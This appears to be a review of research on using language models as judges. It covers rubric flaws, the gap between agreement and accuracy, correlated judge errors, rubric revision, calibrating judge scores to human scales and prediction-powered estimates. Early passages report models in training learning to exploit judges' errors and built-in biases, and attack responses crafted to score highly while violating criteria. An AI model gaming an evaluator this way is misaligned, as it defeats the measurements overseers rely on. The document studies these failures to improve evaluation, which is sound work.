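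A similar problem can occur with rubrics. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such research, describes a weak judge that, measured against a panel of stronger models, wrongly accepted 10.3% of medical criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. As a model trained on a weak judge's medical scores, the share of newly credited criteria that didn't deserve credit rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge. But even after training with the strong judge, judges without the rubric preferred the original model's responses on 78.4% of prompts, so more accurate verdicts didn't make up for a poor rubric.

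*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reaches the more optimistic conclusion that training with rubric scores is robust to wrong rewards. It also uses a stronger model as the reference and doesn't examine which errors lead to which results. The findings may be compatible, because random errors partly cancel out over many responses, while a model can learn to exploit an error the judge makes every time.

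A model in training also has to discover a judge's error before it can exploit it. In another experiment in *Checking the Checkers*, researchers built eight biases into judges. Models learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. Anyone who trains a model on a judge's scores should therefore have experts grade new responses periodically during training and check whether the rate of false accepts is rising.

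## Why agreement among model judges is not accuracy

Expert grades are expensive, so teams look for cheaper signs of a good judge or rubric, such as whether a judge repeats its own scores or whether several judges agree. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, used agreement to screen judges for a model that coaches dental hygiene students. They compared three judges that run on local hardware with two commercial ones. A local judge passed on a metric if its rank correlation with the commercial judges was not detectably different from the correlation between those two. Two of the three local judges passed on six of the seven metrics.

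DeShong and colleagues warn that judges can agree and still be wrong, and they describe expert grading as a final stage that they haven't yet done. In their results, a commercial judge reported hallucinations that none of the other four judges reported. Expert grading is needed because comparing the judges with each other can't show whether these were false alarms or real errors that the other four missed.

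### How a shared error raises agreement

Suppose several judges grade replies to patients, and the quality of the replies has a variance of 1. Each judge's own lasting preferences add 0.5 to the variance of its scores, and random variation from one grading to the next adds another 0.5. Two gradings by the same judge share the quality and the preferences, which make up 1.5 of the total variance of 2, so they correlate at 0.75. Gradings by two different judges share only the quality, so they correlate at 0.50.

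Now suppose that every judge also gives higher scores to replies that sound confident, although confidence has nothing to do with quality. This adds a variance of 2 that all the judges have in common:

| Correlation | No shared error | Shared preference for confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One judge with itself | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| One judge with another | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| One judge with true quality | 0.71 | 0.50 |

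The judges now look more reliable on both of the easy checks, but they are less accurate. Adding more judges hardly helps, because averaging removes only the errors that differ between judges. The average of a very large panel would correlate almost perfectly with quality if there were no shared error, but the shared error limits that correlation to at most 0.58.

### Judges that repeat their own mistakes

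Norman and colleagues measured repeatability and bias in the same judges. The 21 judges made about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks of paired responses. The researchers repeated the grading three to five times for 16 of the judges and showed them each pair in both orders.

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992. It also had the strongest position bias, at 0.192, which corresponds to one position winning about 69% of the time even though each response appeared equally often in both positions. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. On JudgeBench, where one response in each pair is objectively better, Qwen picked the better response only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

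The judges ran at temperature zero, so their high repeatability is unsurprising. A judge that scores one response at a time can't have a position bias, but it can still make other mistakes consistently.

Even agreement with people on one task may not carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench's human preferences and twentieth on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.

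### Judges that make the same mistakes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how much a unanimous verdict proves. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

All nine judges gave the same label on 319 items, and they were right on 290 of these, or 90.9%. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous verdict would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one. Some of these were close calls, since a third of the items came from those that divided people most. But Kohli estimates that differences in difficulty explain only a small part of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent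 judges.

Kohli summarises the overlap as a number of *effective votes*:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

Using better models from different companies doesn't necessarily make the judges' errors independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared panels on 400 pairs of responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models. The three strong judges made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

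A panel can still be useful when its judges' errors overlap. The number of effective votes measures how much independent evidence the judges supply, not how accurate they are. The majority vote of these three judges was right 93.3% of the time, the best of any panel in the comparison. Adding small models to the six strongest judges doubled the number of effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel was right only 91.5% of the time. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data, 21 judge configurations amounted to only about 2.6 effective votes but still did better together than any one of them alone.

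### Comparing judges with people

High agreement between model judges could mean that they all recognise quality or that they all make the same errors. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tried to tell these apart by measuring agreement among models, among people, and between people and models. Three people and five model judges rated each of 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages.

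The first three columns of figures are average correlations between pairs of raters. The last is the judge–human correlation, roughly corrected for random error by dividing it by the square root of the product of the other two. Under classical test theory, it estimates the correlation between what the judges have in common and what the people have in common.

| Rubric | Judge–judge | Human–human | Judge–human | Judge–human, corrected |
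|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

On the last two rubrics, judges agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but judges and people agreed much less. Random error can't explain this, because it would lower all three correlations. The judges must have been responding partly to something that the people weren't. Most of the gap disappeared on task quality, which measures whether an answer meets requirements that a reader can verify.

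The geometry in the title comes from treating each rater's scores as a direction in space, so that the cosine of the angle between two raters is their correlation. Mukherjee and colleagues held out one person at a time and compared that person and the judges with the average of the other two people. Converted back to correlations, their angles give these results:

| Rubric | One judge | Average of five judges | One person |
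|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Averaging helped on every rubric, and on task quality the panel did better than a single person. By the study's extrapolation, even an unlimited number of such judges would not match one person on the other two rubrics, although they would come close on hallucinations (0.43 against 0.44). The contrast between verifiable and subjective rubrics is less certain because it depends on a single verifiable rubric. The difference between judge–judge and judge–human agreement ranged from 0.227 in Bengali to 0.005 in Telugu.

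Model judges can agree poorly with people partly because people agree poorly with each other. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, three model judges had an α of 0.41 with each other on how comprehensive a legal analysis was, while three human annotators had an α of only 0.09. Each judge's correlation with the average human score was between 0.16 and 0.33. With so little agreement among the annotators, even a perfect judge would be expected to reach a correlation of only about 0.48. The judges fall short of that, but by less than their raw correlations suggest.

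Judges can also agree with each other and be right. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of ideological slant in models' writing, scores from pairs of judges correlated at 0.79 and scores from pairs of people at 0.77. The judges' median score correlated with the people's median at 0.85, which the agreement between judges could not have shown by itself. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges accepted more answers than the stricter of two clinicians did, and adding judges did not make the verdicts more valid.

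### Rewriting the clauses on which judges disagree

If judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be ambiguous. It is therefore tempting to have a model find such criteria and clarify them, with no human grades at all. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Sangdo Han and Moonsoo Kim tested this on news summaries (SummEval), medical replies (HealthBench) and replies in casual conversations (USR). Five judges from three companies handled 129,770 requests. The procedure had four steps:

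1. Claude Opus 5.5 split each SummEval and USR rubric into separate clauses. HealthBench's 34 criteria categories stayed as they were, for a total of 75 clauses.
2. The judges applied every clause to a fifth of the material, and the software counted how often each pair of judges gave different verdicts.
3. Claude rewrote the 23 most disputed clauses, using the responses that had divided the judges and the judges' reasons. Where possible, it added examples that all five judges had passed or failed.
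4. The judges graded the remaining material with the old and new rubrics.

Adding examples or context to almost any clause might increase agreement, so as a control, Han and Kim had Claude edit 23 other clauses in the same way. They also set their hypotheses and tests in advance, and counted a change in α as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its confidence interval excluded zero.

| Dataset | Change in α among judges | Difference in α from the control | Change in agreement with people |
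|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

(The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. Agreement with people is Kendall's τ for SummEval, macro-F1 for HealthBench and Spearman's ρ for USR. The drop on HealthBench was not significant after correction for nine tests.)

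On SummEval, rewriting the disputed clauses made the judges agree more with each other, and rewriting other clauses as a control did not. The judges had therefore been reading the disputed clauses differently. But their agreement with the experts didn't detectably change. On all three datasets, the judges agreed with people slightly more after the control edits than after the edits to disputed clauses, though those differences could be due to chance.

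The likely reason is that the editor didn't know which reading the human graders had in mind. Suppose a criterion says that a reply should "mention the main risks of insulin". Three judges accept a reply that mentions only low blood sugar, and two reject it because it leaves out weight gain. An editor might rewrite the criterion to require both risks, and all five judges would then reject the reply. If the physicians had been satisfied with low blood sugar alone, all five judges would now be wrong, whereas three were right before the rewrite.

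The experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit, since the interval for SummEval extends to +0.021. HealthBench was a weak test because only 15% of the final verdicts involved a rewritten criterion. Three of the five judges were Claude models, like the editor, so the editor's wording may have suited them especially well.

A preliminary check with made-up responses found an example of the ambiguity that the procedure is meant to find. A reply meets one HealthBench criterion only if it does not ask the user for more information. Two of the judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, passed a reply that consisted entirely of such questions. Haiku correctly explained that the reply failed the criterion but still passed it, probably because the criterion was worded as a negative.

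### Dropping criteria instead of rewriting them

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, use the same signal but drop disputed criteria instead of rewriting them. Each criterion gets a score based on how often all the judges agree on it:

score = (1 + responses with full agreement) ÷ (2 + all responses)

The strictest version keeps only criteria that score at least 0.80. If the judges fully agree on nine of ten responses, the criterion scores 10/12, or 0.83, and is kept. If they fully agree on only eight, it scores 9/12, or 0.75, and is dropped. The method needs at least three judges.

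On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with human labels, this filter raised the κ between the judges' majority verdict and the human verdict from 0.604 to 0.743. It did much better than rewriting, and it used no human labels to choose the criteria.

However, some of the gain comes from grading an easier set of criteria. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time on 80 clear criteria and 60% of the time on 20 vague ones, for an overall accuracy of 88%. Dropping the vague criteria raises its accuracy to 95% without changing any of its verdicts on the rest. Whether this improves the rubric depends on what the vague criteria measured, as with creativity in Page's essay rubric.

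Agreement among judges also poorly predicted which legal criteria they applied correctly. Its correlation with accuracy against human labels was only 0.13, compared with 0.59 and 0.56 on two sets of financial tasks where the "correct" labels came from a language model. The judges remained lenient on the legal tasks, saying yes 56% to 63% of the time, compared with 47% for people. Filtering out criteria that judges apply inconsistently does not remove errors that they all make.

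*Rubricon* (2026) describes a method that adds and removes rubric criteria, and reports that a second round brought its rubrics closer to expert-written ones. The test compares how the generated and expert-written rubrics rank the same responses. Since the same model applies both, the result shows that the rubrics are similar, but not that the model applies either correctly.

### Using human data to choose criteria

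*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) starts from pairs of responses in which people have already chosen the better one. A model lists how the two responses differ, and the software merges these differences into 20 general criteria. Some criteria separate the responses without predicting which one people prefer. For example, the longer response may win only about half the time. A repair step keeps a criterion only if the preferred response usually scores higher on it.

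Roy and colleagues built each rubric from 1,000 pairs and tested it on up to 3,000 others. They also tested rubrics from other methods, including AgentEval and Auto-Rubric:

| Rubric | α among judges | Human preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 68.2% |
| PReMISE, before the repair | 0.53 | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, after the repair | 0.50 | 68.6% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 68.7% |

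The repair to PReMISE improved accuracy but slightly lowered agreement among judges, so choosing between the two versions by agreement alone would have meant keeping the less accurate one. Auto-Rubric had the lowest agreement of any rubric and the highest accuracy.

The gain is less impressive than it looks, because the original PReMISE rubric was less accurate than any of the rival methods' rubrics, and the repair brought it level with the best of them. With the smallest judge, Qwen3-32B, the repaired rubric did worse than using no rubric. The table's two columns also come from partly different judges, so they can't show how agreement and accuracy are related within one panel.

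Roy and colleagues also tried rewriting criteria, but gave the editor more information than Han and Kim did. The editor saw examples of responses that judges had wrongly accepted or rejected, including some that a model had written to score highly while violating the criterion's purpose. The success rate of such attacks fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, but agreement among judges changed little and accuracy on human preferences stayed at about 65%. Another model decided which attacks had succeeded, and human annotators confirmed only about 73% of the successes it reported.

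No study has compared rewriting, filtering and selection with human data on the same task, but differences in the information each method uses may explain the results. Disagreement shows that a criterion has more than one reading. That is enough reason for a filter to remove the criterion, but rewriting it requires choosing one reading, and human preferences or comments contain evidence about which to choose. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) used experts' comments on drafts for this purpose. The revised rubrics covered more of the criteria in expert-written rubrics, although in some fields they also gained criteria that didn't belong.

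### A procedure for revising a rubric

These results suggest using model judges to find suspect criteria and people to decide what to do about them:

1. Collect responses with human grades and divide them into a revision set and a test set. Keep all responses to the same question in the same set, so that the test includes questions that played no part in the revision.
2. Have at least three judges apply every criterion to the revision set, and rank the criteria by how often the judges disagree.
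3. Compare the judges' verdicts with the human ones on the most disputed criteria. Check a sample of unanimous verdicts too, because a shared error produces no disagreement.
4. Revise only the criteria that need it, using the table below.
5. Grade the test set with the old and the new rubric, and compare how well each set of scores agrees with people.

| Judges | People | What to do |
|---|---|---|
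| Disagree | Agree | State the people's reading in the criterion and add an example |
| Disagree | Disagree | Decide what the criterion should mean and have people grade it again, or drop it |
| Agree with each other, but not with people | Agree | Look for a shared error, such as a misread negative, or leave the criterion to human graders |
| Agree with people | Agree | Leave it unchanged |

For the insulin criterion, the evaluator would look at how the physicians graded replies that mentioned only low blood sugar. If the physicians accepted those replies, the new wording should say that naming one serious risk is enough. If they were split, the evaluator should ask them what a patient needs to know before rewriting the criterion.

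The new rubric should replace the old one only if its scores match human grades more closely on the test set. Greater agreement among the judges alone is not evidence that the scores are more accurate. An evaluator who revises the rubric several times also needs fresh human grades for the final test, as when choosing among several prompts.

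## Adjusting a judge's scores to the human scale

A judge that ranks responses well but scores them all too low causes problems when an evaluator sets a pass mark, compares two judges' scores or tracks an average over time. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, doesn't help if those probabilities are centred too low. The evaluator can instead have people grade a calibration set and use their grades to convert the judge's scores to the human scale.

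### Twelve judges on the same essays

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models from four providers grade 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam. ENEM awards up to 200 points on each of five criteria, for a maximum of 1,000. Eleven of the models also graded 1,400 English essays from ASAP. Each model graded each of its essays three times, and Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and tests before collecting the data.

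On the ENEM essays, the correlation with human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 judges, so it barely distinguishes them. But their mean errors ranged from −189 to +30 points. The table shows five of the judges. Its last column is calculated from the published figures, with the mean error removed.

| Judge | Mean error | Correlation | Root mean squared error | The same, without the mean error |
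|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 | 181 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 165 | 163 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 | 158 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 216 | 157 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 | 153 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the largest error of the 12 judges before the correction and the smallest after it. Llama 3.3 70B starts with a smaller error only because it is nearly unbiased. An evaluator who plans to correct the scores should therefore choose a judge by its error after correction.

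Trained human readers differ much less in severity than the judges do. In each ASAP collection, the two readers' average scores differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages differed by 15% to 33%. Part of this gap is expected because eleven judges will spread out more than two people, but the standard deviation of the judges' severity was still 8 to 15 times the value implied by the two readers.

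The ENEM grades come from websites that correct practice essays, and each essay has only one grade. Nobody knows how reliable these grades are, so human error may explain part of the low correlations. It can't explain the 219-point spread, because all the judges graded the same essays.

### Halo and the null results

Sunkavalli also measured *halo*, the tendency to let one overall impression influence every sub-score. A good essay may deserve high marks for both grammar and argument, so correlated sub-scores alone don't prove halo. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to remove the effects of essay quality, severity and the difficulty of each criterion, then checked how strongly what remained of the sub-scores was correlated.

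There is no good evidence that judges show more halo than trained people. In the planned comparison, this correlation averaged 0.26 for the judges and 0.15 for human readers, but the judges scored ENEM essays and the readers scored two ASAP collections on different criteria. When the judges scored the same ASAP essays on the same criteria as the readers, their median correlation was lower than either reader's on both collections. It was 0.19 on one, where the two readers had 0.36 and 0.47, and 0.37 on the other, where the readers had 0.53 and 0.59. Grading each criterion in a separate prompt still reduced the median correlation across six inexpensive judges from 0.31 to 0.16.

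Another planned test checked whether correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with people. The correction produced 16 reversals in the ranking by QWK, but the largest was 0.029, far below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance. The test could have missed smaller real effects.

Repeated grading didn't solve the accuracy problem either. Every judge's scores were stable after one or two gradings. But even with three gradings, the best judge's error was smaller than the difference between two trained readers on only one of the four ASAP collections.

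### Four ways to convert scores

Suppose a judge gives five essays 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 out of 10, and people give them 4, 6, 5, 7 and 8. The judge's average is 5 and the human average is 6.

The simplest conversion is a *constant shift*, which here adds 1 to every score. It assumes that the judge is equally severe with weak and strong work. Sunkavalli's ENEM judges scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low, so no constant can correct both errors. Some of that pattern is an artefact, because essays with very high human scores include many that the human overrated. To avoid this, Sunkavalli grouped ASAP essays by one reader's score and measured the judges' errors against the other reader's score. Judges still compressed the scale on two collections, but not on the third, and they stretched it on the fourth.

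*Linear regression* can also stretch or compress the scale. It finds the line a + b × (judge's score) with the smallest squared error. The slope comes from each score's distance from its average:

b = [(−3)(−2) + (−1)(0) + (0)(−1) + (1)(1) + (3)(2)] ÷ [9 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 9] = 13/20 = 0.65

a = 6 − 0.65 × 5 = 2.75

A judge's score of 2 becomes 4.05, and an 8 becomes 7.95. The method assumes a linear relationship between the judge's scores and human scores. It fails if, for example, the judge separates weak essays well but gives everything above average an 8. It may also be unreliable for scores outside the range of the calibration set.

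*Isotonic regression* assumes only that the expected human score never falls as the judge's score rises, not that the two follow a straight line. People gave a 6 to the essay the judge scored 4 and a 5 to the essay it scored 5, which breaks this rule, so the method gives both essays the average, 5.5. With few human grades, it fits random errors and the adjusted scores change in large steps. It also gives the same score to some responses that the judge had scored differently.

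*Quantile matching*, called equipercentile equating in educational testing, replaces the judge's lowest score with the lowest human score, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. It reproduces the distribution of human scores in the calibration set but ignores which human score belongs to which essay, so it works well only if the judge ranks the essays well.

| Essay | Judge | Human | Shift | Linear | Isotonic | Quantile |
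|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4.05 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5.35 | 5.5 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6.00 | 5.5 | 6 |
| D | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6.65 | 7 | 7 |
| E | 8 | 8 | 9 | 7.95 | 8 | 8 |
| Mean squared error | 1.80 | – | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Isotonic regression has the smallest error here partly because it is flexible enough to fit these five essays closely. A fair comparison would test the methods on other essays.

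### Accurate scores or a realistic distribution

Linear regression minimises squared error, while quantile matching reproduces the distribution of human scores. The difference is large when the judge's correlation r with people is low. Regression pulls scores towards the human average and leaves a mean squared error of (1 − r²) times the variance of the human scores. Matching the human mean and standard deviation keeps the full spread but leaves an error of 2(1 − r) times that variance. If r is 0.5, these factors are 0.75 and 1, so matching is no more accurate than giving every response the average human score.

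This explains why quantile matching reduced error the least in Sunkavalli's study. With 100 human grades, the judges' average root mean squared error on other ENEM essays fell from 191 points to 160 with a constant shift and 154 with linear regression, but only to 178 with quantile matching. Sunkavalli attributes the quantile matching result to overfitting. But with the human scores' standard deviation of about 180 points and the average correlation of 0.515, the two formulas give errors of 154 for regression and 177 for matching without any overfitting. The uncorrected judges' error was also higher than the roughly 180 points that would result from giving every essay the average human score.

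Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, make the opposite recommendation. They compared 17 conversion methods on five datasets with a five-point scale, and ranked quantile matching first. Its lead in accuracy was small, with a median mean absolute error of 0.53 points, against 0.55 for linear regression and 0.57 for isotonic regression. It was clearly better at matching the distribution of human scores. Its converted scores would have to move 0.26 points on average to match that distribution, compared with 0.36 for linear regression and 0.40 for isotonic regression. For methods that update after each grade, the comparison also seems to use the point where they did best on the test data, which would favour quantile matching over methods fitted once. Linear regression is the better default for individual scores, and quantile matching suits a report on how many responses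 fall at each level.

Converting a judge's scores can greatly change which essays pass. With Nova Lite as the judge and a pass mark of 600, 56% of all ENEM essays passed by the human score but failed by the judge's. Shifting the judge's scores by a constant based on 100 human grades reduced this to 10%. But the share that passed only by the judge's score rose from 1% to 16%, so the judge still got 26% of the decisions wrong. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges should make such decisions alone.

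### How many human grades a conversion needs

Sunkavalli recommends 30 to 100 human grades. With a constant shift, the error on new essays was 167 points with 10 grades, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. If the errors that remain after a perfect shift have variance σ², estimating the shift from n grades gives an expected squared error of σ²(1 + 1/n) on a new essay. With σ at 160, the square roots for 10, 30 and 100 grades are 168, 163 and 161, close to the measured errors.

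Ten grades may be almost enough for converting a single essay's score, but an average over thousands of essays needs more. With n grades, the shift has a standard error of 160/√n points, which is 51 points for 10 grades and 16 for 100. This adds little to the uncertainty in a single essay's score, which is already 160 points. It matters a lot for the average, because every converted score contains the same error and averaging doesn't reduce it.

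Other recommendations for how many examples to use vary widely. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) supplies a fixed set of 32 conversations for matching the mean and standard deviation, chosen to work well with all the judges in the study. A random set needed 128 conversations to do almost as well. Subasic and colleagues found that stopping after 100 or 200 grades worked better than any of five automatic stopping rules. Mukherjee and colleagues found linear rescaling unreliable with fewer than about 40 grades.

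Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared a Bayesian version of linear regression with a neural network that can learn curved relationships. The Bayesian version starts from the assumption that the judge's scores are roughly right and revises it as grades come in. It can also share information between rubrics, so a new rubric with five grades can borrow from older ones, though Morandi tested only one rubric. Both methods had 100 or 1,500 reference grades on a 1-to-5 scale:

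| Method | Grades | Mean absolute error | Correlation | Mismatch in distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 0.738 | 0.896 | 0.156 |
| Bayesian linear | 100 | 0.356 | 0.896 | 0.031 |
| Bayesian linear | 1,500 | 0.359 | 0.896 | 0.037 |
| Neural network | 100 | 0.340 | 0.917 | 0.058 |
| Neural network | 1,500 | 0.320 | 0.922 | 0.026 |

(The mismatch is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions.)

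More grades didn't help the linear method, because a straight line can't fit a curve well no matter how much data is used. Morandi recommends the linear method for 50 to 100 grades and the network for 1,000 or more. The evidence for preferring the linear method with fewer grades is weak. With 100 grades, the network had a smaller mean absolute error, and the linear method's better distribution was probably luck. When Morandi repeated the linear fit 50 times with new random data, the distribution mismatch averaged 0.060, about the same as the network's single result of 0.058.

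The data also suited the network, because Morandi created the judge's scores with a formula that included a curve. Real judges may have simpler or messier errors. The reference grades came from GPT-4, not people.

The studies disagree largely because they measure different things. Fitting a shift means estimating one number, fitting a line two, and fitting a neural network thousands, so these methods need different amounts of data. A few human grades will improve a judge that is 150 points too severe but may worsen one that is 20 points too severe. More grades are needed when the human grades are noisier, or when the goal is a good average rather than a small improvement in individual scores.

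How well a conversion works also depends on the task. In Subasic and colleagues' comparison, no method worked well on BiGGen Bench, where every question has its own rubric. Using ten times as many grades reduced the error by only 4.3% across all the datasets. A conversion for one rubric may also not suit another. When Sunkavalli replaced ENEM's five criteria with a single overall score, some judges became up to 0.79 standard deviations more severe and others up to 0.41 more lenient.

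### Why a conversion can't repair a wrong ranking

A shift, a line with a positive slope, isotonic regression and quantile matching are all *monotone*, meaning they never reverse the order of two scores. Suppose a judge that favours length gives a long reply 8 and a short one 7, while people give them 6 and 8. A monotone conversion can at best tie the two replies; it can't put the short one ahead. In Subasic and colleagues' data, the median rank correlation between the judge's scores and people's was 0.494 both before and after conversion.

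Changing the order requires information besides the score. A regression that also used length could learn to subtract points from long replies. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, use the judge's written reasons in this way. Software turns the reasons into a list of numbers, and the regression gives each number a weight:

predicted human score = c + w₀ × judge's score + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …

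Here e₁, e₂ and so on represent the reasons. Two responses with the same score can now get different predictions, for example if the judge mentioned a factual error in only one of them. The formula returns the original score when w₀ is 1 and c and the weights on the reasons are all 0. A penalty on large weights limits overfitting.

The published version, *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration* (2026), reports consistent improvements over the original judges on the measures that the regressions optimised, and results competitive with training a judge by the TRACT method. It recommends the approach where human feedback is limited, but the two datasets with individual ratings had about 8,600 and 20,300 training examples. With only 50 human grades, it is safer to shift the judge's scores by a constant or fit a straight line.

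Combining judges differently for each response can also change the order. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of ten judges would score close to the experts, based on features such as length and topic. The system averages the scores of the judges predicted to be most reliable, giving more weight to the better ones. On summaries and on answers based on retrieved documents, its rankings matched people's rankings better than those of single judges or fixed panels did.

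### Correcting a pass rate

Sometimes only the average matters. Suppose a judge passes 60% of a chatbot's replies. On the calibration set, it passed 10% of the replies that people failed (false accepts) and failed 5% of those that people passed (false rejects). If θ is the true pass rate, the judge passes 95% of the good replies and 10% of the bad ones:

0.60 = 0.95θ + 0.10(1 − θ)

θ = (0.60 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10 − 0.05) = 0.588

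Of 1,000 replies, 588 are good. The judge passes 559 of these and 41 of the 412 bad ones, for a total of 600. Correcting for the judge's errors lowers the pass rate from 60% to 58.8%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, in the same way, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the corrected rate with a confidence interval.

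The correction is small here because the judge's false accepts and false rejects nearly cancel. If the same judge passed only 20% of replies, the corrected rate would be 11.8%, and almost half of the replies it passed would be false accepts.

The interval must include the uncertainty in the error rates. Suppose the judge graded 1,000 replies and its error rates were estimated from another 100 good and 100 bad replies. The standard error of the corrected rate is then about 0.028, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.53 to 0.64. Treating the error rates as exact would understate the standard error as 0.018.

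*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction is unstable when the judge is weak. If both error rates are 40%, the formula divides by only 0.20, which makes any error in the observed pass rate five times as large. The formula can also return impossible values, such as negative rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a judge to find similar points in different reviews of scientific papers, sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate is below the judge's false-accept rate of 3.2%.

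Adjusting scores is harder still when faults are rare. *Catching One in Five* (2026) estimates that a judge of AI agents that carry out transactions recognised about a fifth of the kinds of failure. If a judge catches 20% of faulty conversations and raises no false alarms, an observed fault rate of 4% means a true rate of 20%. If the judge reports no faults, the formula gives a rate of zero, but the judge may have missed faults that are there, and only human grades can rule that out.

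The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new responses as on the calibration set. This is doubtful if another system wrote the responses in the calibration set. On the German law exams, for instance, Gemini-3.1-Pro was far more lenient with models' solutions than with people's.

### The prediction-powered estimate

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects an average without estimating error rates, and it works for numerical scores too. People grade a random sample of n responses, and the judge grades that sample and N others:

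estimate = average judge's score on the N others + average of (human score − judge's score) on the sample

Suppose the judge's scores average 72 on 2,000 replies. On a separate sample of 100, the judge averages 74 and people average 69, so the judge scores 5 points too high. The estimated human average for the 2,000 replies is therefore 72 − 5 = 67. This is lower than 69 because the judge's higher average on the sample suggests that it happened to contain slightly better replies.

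*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the advantage of this approach. The human grades remove the judge's bias, and additional judge's scores reduce the variance without adding new bias. This holds only if the human-graded responses are a random sample of the responses in question. If they are, and the N others are separate from them, the variance is

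variance = Var(f) ÷ N + Var(y − f) ÷ n

where f is the judge's score and y the human one. Suppose both have a standard deviation of 20, and their difference has a standard deviation of 10. The variance is 400/2,000 + 100/100 = 1.2, for a standard error of 1.1 points. The 100 human grades alone would have a standard error of 20/√100 = 2, and it would take about 333 of them to do as well as the combination.

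A poor judge can make the estimate worse. If f and y have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, their difference varies as much as the human scores do. The estimate's variance is then 0.2 + 4 = 4.2, slightly more than the 4 from human grades alone. Most of the judges in Sunkavalli's study were close to this point.

A refinement called PPI++ avoids the problem by choosing how much to rely on the judge:

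estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the others − judge's average on the sample)

With λ at 0, this is the human average, and with λ at 1, it is the original estimate. The variance is smallest when

λ = Cov(y, f) ÷ [Var(f) × (1 + n/N)]

For the judge with a correlation of 0.5, λ is 0.48 and the standard error is 1.75. The judge now helps a little, though about 31 more human grades would give the same precision without it.

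### When the judge's version changes

Any of these corrections can become wrong overnight if the provider updates the judge. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the ENEM essays:

| Change of judge | Shift in average score | Change in QWK with people (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
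| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
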